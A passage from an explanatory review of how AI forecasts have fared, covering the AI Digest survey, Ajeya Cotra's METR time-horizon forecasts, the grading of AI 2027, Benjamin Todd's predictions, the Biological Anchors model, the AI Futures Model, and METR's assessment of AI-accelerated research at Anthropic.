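| Will its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rise from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |
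| Will its rating for model autonomy rise from low to medium? | 65% | Yes |
| Will its rating for persuasion rise from medium to high? | 40% | No answer (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The three risk forecasts that resolved have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. Most of the error came from the 30% forecast that a model would reach OpenAI's "high" threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model could reach it either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents explained why the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right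 about that. But GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition, which they had also thought unlikely.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast, which was little more than half of what the companies earned. The question asked for annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so respondents who thought it meant total revenue for 2025 would have answered too low. Epoch AI doubts that many people misread it this way. Of the 33 who explained their answer, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

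An outdated starting figure hurt the forecast more. The survey listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. In proportional terms, the outdated figure accounts for roughly half the miss, and respondents' underestimate of growth accounts for the rest.

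The respondents erred in the opposite direction on public concern, overestimating how much it would grow. The share of Americans naming technology as a concern rose by about a fifth of a percentage point, while the median respondent had expected about one and a half points. Some of those who gave much higher figures expected job losses or worries about AI safety to draw the public's attention. They thought about AI a great deal and seem to have overestimated how soon everyone else would do the same.

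Epoch AI suggests that the respondents did worse on these questions partly because they had less data to extrapolate from. That explanation fits the revenue question only loosely, since revenue has a past trend, as benchmarks do. But it fits the ratings and the polling, because forecasters had to guess how a company or the public would react to better AI.

### Ajeya Cotra and the choice of a trend

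Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third out of about 400 respondents in the AI Digest survey. She submitted her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She still overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was too low by almost as much as the median forecast.

On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the year, including one for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of December. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

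METR calculates a time horizon by giving an AI more than a hundred software tasks, usually six times each, and recording how often it succeeds. It then fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the time a skilled person needs for the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The AI's chance of success on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

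#### Three doubling times

When Cotra made her forecast, the longest horizon was about five hours. If it doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it will be:

Horizon = 5 hours × 2^(t/d)

The difficulty is choosing *d*. METR's original paper estimated 212 days for the whole period since 2019 and 118 days for the period since 2024. In 2025 alone, horizons doubled about every three and a half months. The notes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra's later review of her forecast, work out what each rate implied for the end of 2026. They also mention that the five-hour figure belonged to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025, so the extrapolation should have begun five weeks earlier. Correcting this raises all three results:

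| Doubling time | Period it describes | Starting on 1 January 2026 | Starting on 24 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 118 days | Since 2024 | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours | 68 hours |

All three rows continue an exponential trend from the same measurement, yet the highest result is more than three times the lowest. Cotra used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, then raised her estimate to 24 because progress might have sped up. She now thinks she should have relied only on the most recent year.

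That advice would have worked in 2026, but a short period contains fewer models, so a couple of unusual releases can change the rate. People who expected a sudden acceleration had been wrong only a year earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen reasonably strong arguments that AI might reach a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. That August, Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, put the current pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. A careful forecaster in January could have defended any row of the table, although the right one is easy to pick in hindsight.

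#### The retraction and the result

Cotra withdrew her median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by December within two months of making it. By then METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, called the 24-hour median no longer very plausible. Cotra guessed that AI would exceed 100 hours on the same sort of task, if anyone could still measure it.

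The 12-hour figure was very uncertain. METR had first published 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its statistical model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the AI was succeeding at most of the hardest tasks available. Cotra relied more on the raw results. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six attempts. But people had been timed on only five of those 19 tasks, and METR had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that errors in the human times might be inflating the best models' 50% horizons, and that correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%.

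In May METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which meant they could not properly test Cotra's forecast of 24 hours. On 20 November METR restored the measurement with a new set of tasks, some of them much longer, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

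If a working week means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was much too low, and the result is at the edge of the range she had given a one-in-five chance. Extrapolating the trend since 2024 would have come close. Her March guess, however, looks too high. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 40 hours in late November becomes about 52 hours by the end of December, only half what she expected. These comparisons are approximate because METR changed the tasks between the forecast and the result, as Cotra had expected.

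The choice of tasks also affects how hard it is for AI to double its time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who measures the doubling time while AI is still progressing through tasks shorter than 30 minutes will expect later doublings too soon.

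Some of Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 seem to be more accurate so far. She predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166. Revenue may again exceed the forecast. Cotra expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $110 billion by December, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had already reached $100 billion in July.

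### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast from the safety community. It tells a detailed story of AI progress from mid-2025 to superhuman AI in 2027, with figures and dates that readers could compare with events as they happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so by their own estimates reality was more likely than not to fall behind the story.

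They now measure how far behind it has fallen with a "pace of progress", where 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as it did in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if something took ten months to reach a level that it reached in six and a half months in the scenario, its pace is 0.65.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project in February, was the first full grading of the scenario and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Dividing the scenario's timelines by 0.65 gives an adjusted forecast. The scenario began in April 2025 and had AI take over programming 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the speed, that would take 32 months, until late 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario reached after 33 months, at the end of 2027, would take 51 months, until mid-2029. The AI Futures Project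 then moved both dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. They had good reason to do this, since computing power would otherwise have made up almost half the grade. Counting all 15 predictions equally is also defensible, and would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

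#### The mistake in the graph

The accuracy of AI 2027's time-horizon forecast depends on which version one grades. AI 2027 was published with a graph of how the 80% time horizon would grow if the scenario came true. Its authors later found that they had drawn the curve wrongly. METR's measurements were rising at 0.66 times the pace of the original curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from the same model.

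The corrected curve is the right one for judging whether the model was any good. To decide how far to trust the published forecasts, readers should use the graph that people saw in April 2025, mistake included, because someone who planned around it would have expected AI to master long programming tasks considerably sooner than it did.

The scenario's other predictions for 2025 had mixed results. The best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The race between companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

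One of the worst-graded predictions was how much AI would speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project explains that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. By late 2025, AI was providing about as much help as the project had thought it was providing in early 2025, so there appeared to have been no progress. The project's forecast of how quickly the speedup would grow may have been much less wrong than its estimate of the starting level.

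#### The later grades

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase reflects faster progress, but they also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the SWE-bench miss, so the two grades don't measure quite the same thing. They still reported clear failures. Their biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI, and the Chinese government had not brought the country's AI projects together as it did in the scenario.

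In November they announced that AI progress was ahead of the scenario in one respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level the scenario reaches five months later. In August, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, the AI Futures Model.

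This comparison covers a single quantity at a single company, so it is not a new overall grade. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. At the low end, AI's contribution would be far below the 1.7 that the comparison depends on.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks AI 2027 is failing badly on a more important measure, the length of research tasks that AI completes inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to calculate that the original AI 2027 scenario implied 80% time horizons more than 100 times as long as those at the two companies. Real work is messier than METR's time horizon tests, which use self-contained tasks with results that a computer can check. METR's new tests point to the same difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains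 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

But the AI 2027 graph predicted time horizons on the kind of task METR uses, and on that measure the predicted pace was at worst about one and a half times the actual pace. Naam's figures are better evidence that long horizons on tidy tasks don't imply equally long horizons in a research laboratory. They also leave out Anthropic, whose data led the AI Futures Project to change its mind, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

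### Benjamin Todd's forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has reviewed his own predictions as well as other people's. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and described what the existing trends implied for the end of 2026. Todd now counts about three of those statements as on track and three or four as too slow. The formal forecasts that he made after joining the expert panel that August are easier to check:

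| Question | Todd's median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Over 3 hours by spring 2026; he considers 6 on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, by 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Frontier AI companies' revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

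Todd concludes that three of the five were within his stated ranges and two were much too slow. The successes could still become misses, because the deadlines for the time horizon and revenue forecasts have not passed, but the two misses are final. His count also omits his worst forecast, although he discusses it just afterwards. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium problem by December 2027, and AI seems to have done so in September 2026.

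One reason he gives for his errors is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or progress would return to its older rate. He often chose a figure halfway between them. The faster trend continued, so he underestimated progress. Cotra made nearly the same compromise a year later, with a similar result.

His other mistake was to think about benchmark scores in percentage points. When AI improves steadily, a low score tends to grow by a constant multiple. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% after two more years, while doubling the score every six months gives 64%. Doubling works only while scores are low, because it has to stop before 100%. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, but he made most of those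 later forecasts less than a year ago.

### Which way the errors ran

These forecasters did not lean the same way on every subject, or from one year to the next:

| Quantity | Forecasts for 2025 | Forecasts for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Too fast (AI Digest, Cotra, AI 2027) | |
| Time horizon | Too fast on the published AI 2027 graph, about right on the corrected one | Too slow (Cotra in January), then apparently too fast (Cotra in March) |
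| Advanced mathematics | About right (AI Digest) | Far too slow (Todd) |
| AI companies' revenue | Too slow (AI Digest, Cotra), slightly too slow (AI 2027) | Too slow (AI 2027), possibly too fast (Todd) |
| Public concern | Too fast (AI Digest, Cotra) | Too fast (AI 2027) |

Forecasters usually underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow and consistently overestimated how fast public concern would rise. AI 2027, which many readers thought extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The boldest forecasters overestimated progress in AI capabilities in 2025 and underestimated it in early 2026.

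The reversal may have happened partly because forecasters learned from the earlier mistake. The AI Futures Project moved its timelines later over the course of 2025, as AI fell behind its scenario. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI programming had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They shortened their assumed doubling time for time horizons from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Starting from five hours in January, the old assumption gives about 23 hours by the end of the year, almost the same as Cotra's 24. So a reader can't improve the community's capability forecasts by adding a fixed correction, because moving them all later after seeing the results for 2025 would have made the forecasts for 2026 worse.

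There are too few results to say much more about whether forecasts systematically run too slow or too fast. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents but only 11 questions, ten of which resolved, and having many respondents doesn't make up for having so few questions. The median forecast underestimated progress on four of the five benchmarks. Even if forecasters had no bias and their errors were independent, at least four of the five forecasts would miss in the same direction three times in eight.

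The questions also overlap. Epoch AI notes that a model's scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so a single unexpectedly good model can make several forecasts wrong at once. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all five would be about as informative as the average of 1.7 independent errors. Revenue, risk ratings and time horizons also depend partly on how good the best models are. Adding more measures of the same progress lengthens the record without adding much evidence.

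The people involved overlap too, and several graded their own work. Eli Lifland co-wrote AI 2027 and took the AI Digest survey. He also chose the survey's scoring method and decided how its questions resolved, so he kept his name off the leaderboard. Three of his colleagues allowed their names to appear, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Those are good results, but they may not represent the whole group because staff could choose whether to share their names.

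There is little sign that the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario gently. In autumn 2025 another LessWrong post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found the world only about a month behind the scenario after six months, a pace of roughly 83%. A few months later, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 65%. The bigger problem with self-grading is that forecasters choose which forecasts to grade. Cotra, Todd and the AI Futures Project recorded numerical forecasts and publicly reviewed them later, but most people in the safety community have done neither.

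## Models that predict when very advanced AI will arrive

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival yet, but many of these forecasts come from mathematical models, and people can check a model's inputs much sooner. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020), the best-known model of the early 2020s, put the median date in the early 2050s, and one of its inputs has turned out to be far too low. The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. Within a year, evidence from inside Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount that was very unlikely under the model.

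### How Biological Anchors worked

Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon it should prepare for "transformative AI". She defined this as AI that makes the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She forecast its arrival by estimating when someone could afford the computation needed to train a single model with that effect.

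Cotra explained the method in 2021 to Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. It starts with the human brain. If each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten calculations each time, the whole brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model in 2020 would have to perform about ten times as many. It could do without some human abilities, but the things people design are usually less efficient than their evolved counterparts, as cameras are less efficient than eyes.

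Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra made six estimates of how much computation training would take, which she called anchors. She extrapolated three of them from how training computation rises with a model's size, and these ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ calculations. The highest anchor was all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. The six estimates spanned a factor of about 10²², and she combined them into a weighted average.

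Cotra then forecast how quickly effective compute would grow, based on how much companies would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Transformative AI would become affordable when effective compute reached the required level.

### The growth rate that was too low

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the forecast using later measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms:

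| Yearly growth | Cotra's assumption | Measured, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | About 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The effect on the date is easy to work out if growth is constant:

Years needed = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. According to Astral Codex Ten, training AGI would take about 10¹² times as many.

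| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both of Cotra's assumptions | 3.6x | 22 years |
| Only the training computation corrected | 4.7x | 18 years |
| Only the algorithms corrected | 8.3x | 13 years |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 12 years |

Starting in 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 at the slow rate and 2032 at the fast one. This calculation is simpler than the full model, so it doesn't reproduce Cotra's median of 2053. But correcting the full model has a similar effect. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median to 2043. Another analyst, John Crox, put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's version and got 2030.

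Cotra took her figure for algorithms mainly from a study of image-recognition programs. By 2019, the best program needed 44 times less computation than a famous 2012 program to reach the same accuracy. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7x improvement each year. Cotra reduced this to 1.3x. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly at a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but can't directly reduce the computation needed to train a transformative model, because nobody has trained one yet.

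This adjustment made the error worse, but the original 1.7x would also have been too low. With that figure, the gap would have taken 18 years to close. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slow where researchers have already found the easy improvements, as they had in image recognition, and fast at the frontier of AI.

By contrast, errors in the anchors, the strangest part of the report, hardly mattered. Even at Cotra's slow growth rate, a tenfold error in the computation required moves the predicted date by less than two years. The very high and very low anchors also roughly cancelled out, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

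Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks Cotra's forecast is about 20 years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so he can compare her date only with other forecasts, and he is a co-author of AI 2027, which predicts AGI much sooner than she did. The error in the growth rate, however, doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. A similar error could happen again, since 10.7x is itself a five-year average and may not last.

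### Which critics were right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He thought comparisons with the brain revealed little about what AGI would need, and that some new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. That has not happened so far. AI has kept improving mainly through more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed.

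But Yudkowsky had another argument for expecting AGI before the 2050s, which has held up better. Existing methods might produce AGI early, and if they were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find something faster. Cotra's model covered only existing methods, so her date should have been closer to a latest date than to a best guess.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. Most of the error turned out to come from the model's forecast for algorithms, not from Moore's law. Nostalgebraist had also pointed out, though only briefly, that this forecast relied on one paper about image recognition, and that Cotra admitted having spent less time on the forecast than on any other part of the model.

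Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest to identifying what was wrong with Cotra's model. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. He also argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. In the simple calculation above, varying algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x a year gives dates from 2033 to 2042. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as many people now expect.

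The error mattered less for the report's original purpose. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy's most important question was whether transformative AI had a realistic chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Her report concluded that it did, and a faster growth rate strengthens that conclusion. The report would have been a much worse guide for someone planning a career around transformative AI arriving in the 2050s.

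### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model also forecasts when effective compute will reach a required level, but it uses the level at which AI could take over programming at an AI company, rather than one based on the brain. The AI Futures Project calls this milestone the Automated Coder: AI so good that the company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

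The model also includes a feedback loop in which, as AI does more of the programming, researchers can test more ideas, so algorithms improve faster and produce better AI. After the Automated Coder, the most important quantity is "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. When AI has enough of it, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities gives a range of dates. Each author supplies their own values, then adjusts the result for whatever they think the model leaves out.

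In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives to METR's time horizons for estimating the level needed for an Automated Coder. One uses AI companies' revenue and the other uses "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. They prefer uplift and give a simplified calculation, which assumes that the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

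Months needed = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20x speedup. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated arrival date was May 2028.

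None of these inputs is well known. After a correction for one unusually strong model, surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But Kokotajlo thought the current uplift might be as low as 1.04x, which would delay the date until spring 2030. The growth rate matters as much here as it did in Biological Anchors, but the target is much closer, so a similar proportional error shifts the date by fewer years.

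All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards values that confirmed their existing views.

### How the authors' dates moved

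Few forecasters have published as full a history of their own views as Kokotajlo and Lifland. These are their median dates for AGI, from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
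| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers overstated the change after April 2025 by comparing AI 2027's most likely year with the later medians. Kokotajlo's own median moved by about two and a half years.

New evidence about AI explains only part of the shift to later dates. Kokotajlo thought events were falling somewhat behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the group's earlier timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. About half of his four-year change therefore came from switching models.

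Both authors moved their dates earlier again in April 2026, after AI programming improved faster than they had expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. These forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development. The group had not applied that assumption consistently in its earlier forecasts, which may explain some of the change in dates.

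On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected SAR in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The largest reason for the change was a report published five days before the announcement.

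### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

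The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

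METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast, AI alone has made it about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the credit. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR, however, thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025.

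Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, so they have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

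Some related facts make the conclusion more credible. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Anthropic treats a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

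Progress has also sped up before without AI doing most of the work. Epoch AI found that scores on its index rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, when companies began to develop reasoning models and use more reinforcement learning. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the pace in this faster period, which makes the new speed-up more remarkable. But the earlier speed-up also shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace by itself.

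#### Why a doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.)

Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the growth rate of effective compute. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

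Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiments are equally important:

Speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the speed with the same computing power. She estimates that the initial doubling required a labour speed-up of four to nine times, a range that allows for uncertainty about how much AI has contributed. Keeping up the faster pace requires a larger speed-up because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

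Under the same formula, more computing power for experiments could also explain the acceleration. If it rose to four times what its old trend predicted, algorithms would improve twice as fast without any help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this a likely cause. He points out that METR's argument against a compute explanation was about compute for training. He had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. He also objects that faster progress in AI research isn't evidence that AI will soon be superhuman at everything else, since other fields may need data that is slow to collect. That objection applies to the 35–65% forecast for AI that outperforms experts at virtually all tasks, but not to the forecast of SAR.

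### What the surprise implies about the model

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. When something so unlikely happens, it may be chance, but the model may also be wrong. Suppose someone in August thought there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given the speed-up a 40% chance. The probability that the model was badly wrong and the speed-up happened would be 10% × 40%, or 4%. The probability that the model was not badly wrong and the speed-up happened would be 90% × 4%, or 3.6%. After seeing the speed-up, this person should think it slightly more likely than not that the model is badly wrong.

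The calculation assumes that the speed-up is 1.7x. If the true overall increase is 1.4x, which is METR's figure for all developers, and AI is responsible for 80% of it, AI's contribution is only about 1.3x.

Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. They still used it, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for SAR in those futures was February 2027. This filtering is reasonable if the model is basically sound. But if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few simulations that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons, and the later dates they predict would not be very reliable.

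For this reason, the paper also includes several simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Doing the same with the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic gave late 2027, and with staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, mid-2028. These results don't depend on the full model, but nearly all depend on about a year of data from a single company. If 2026 was an unusually good year for Anthropic, most of the dates are too early.

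### When changing a forecast is a good sign

Frequent changes don't by themselves show that a forecaster is unreliable. Someone who never changed a forecast while AI improved as much as it has since 2020 would be ignoring the evidence. A better test is whether other people could have predicted the direction of the changes.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and a new set of benchmark results is due next month. Good results would raise the forecast to 50% and poor ones would lower it to 30%. If the two are equally likely, the average of the possible future forecasts is 40%, the same as today's. But if the forecaster thinks good results are 80% likely, the average is 46%, and that should be the forecast now. In general:

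Forecast today = average of the possible forecasts tomorrow, weighted by their probability

A forecaster who expects to revise upwards should therefore do it straight away.

The rule applies exactly to probabilities but only loosely to median dates. If AGI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, even a perfect forecaster's median would always be about six and a half years away, so it would move a year later with every year that passed without AGI. Some drift towards later dates therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, but Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, which is more than the passing of nine months can explain.

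The forecasts made before 2025 do badly on this test. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in 16. Kokotajlo's median also fell repeatedly, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022. Cotra moved hers to 2040 within two years of publishing Biological Anchors. The pattern looks more like people changing their minds too slowly than like a series of real surprises, though AI may have surprised them several times, as GPT-4 did. In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks and moved his median ten years earlier. By January 2024, he had moved it another 12 years earlier.

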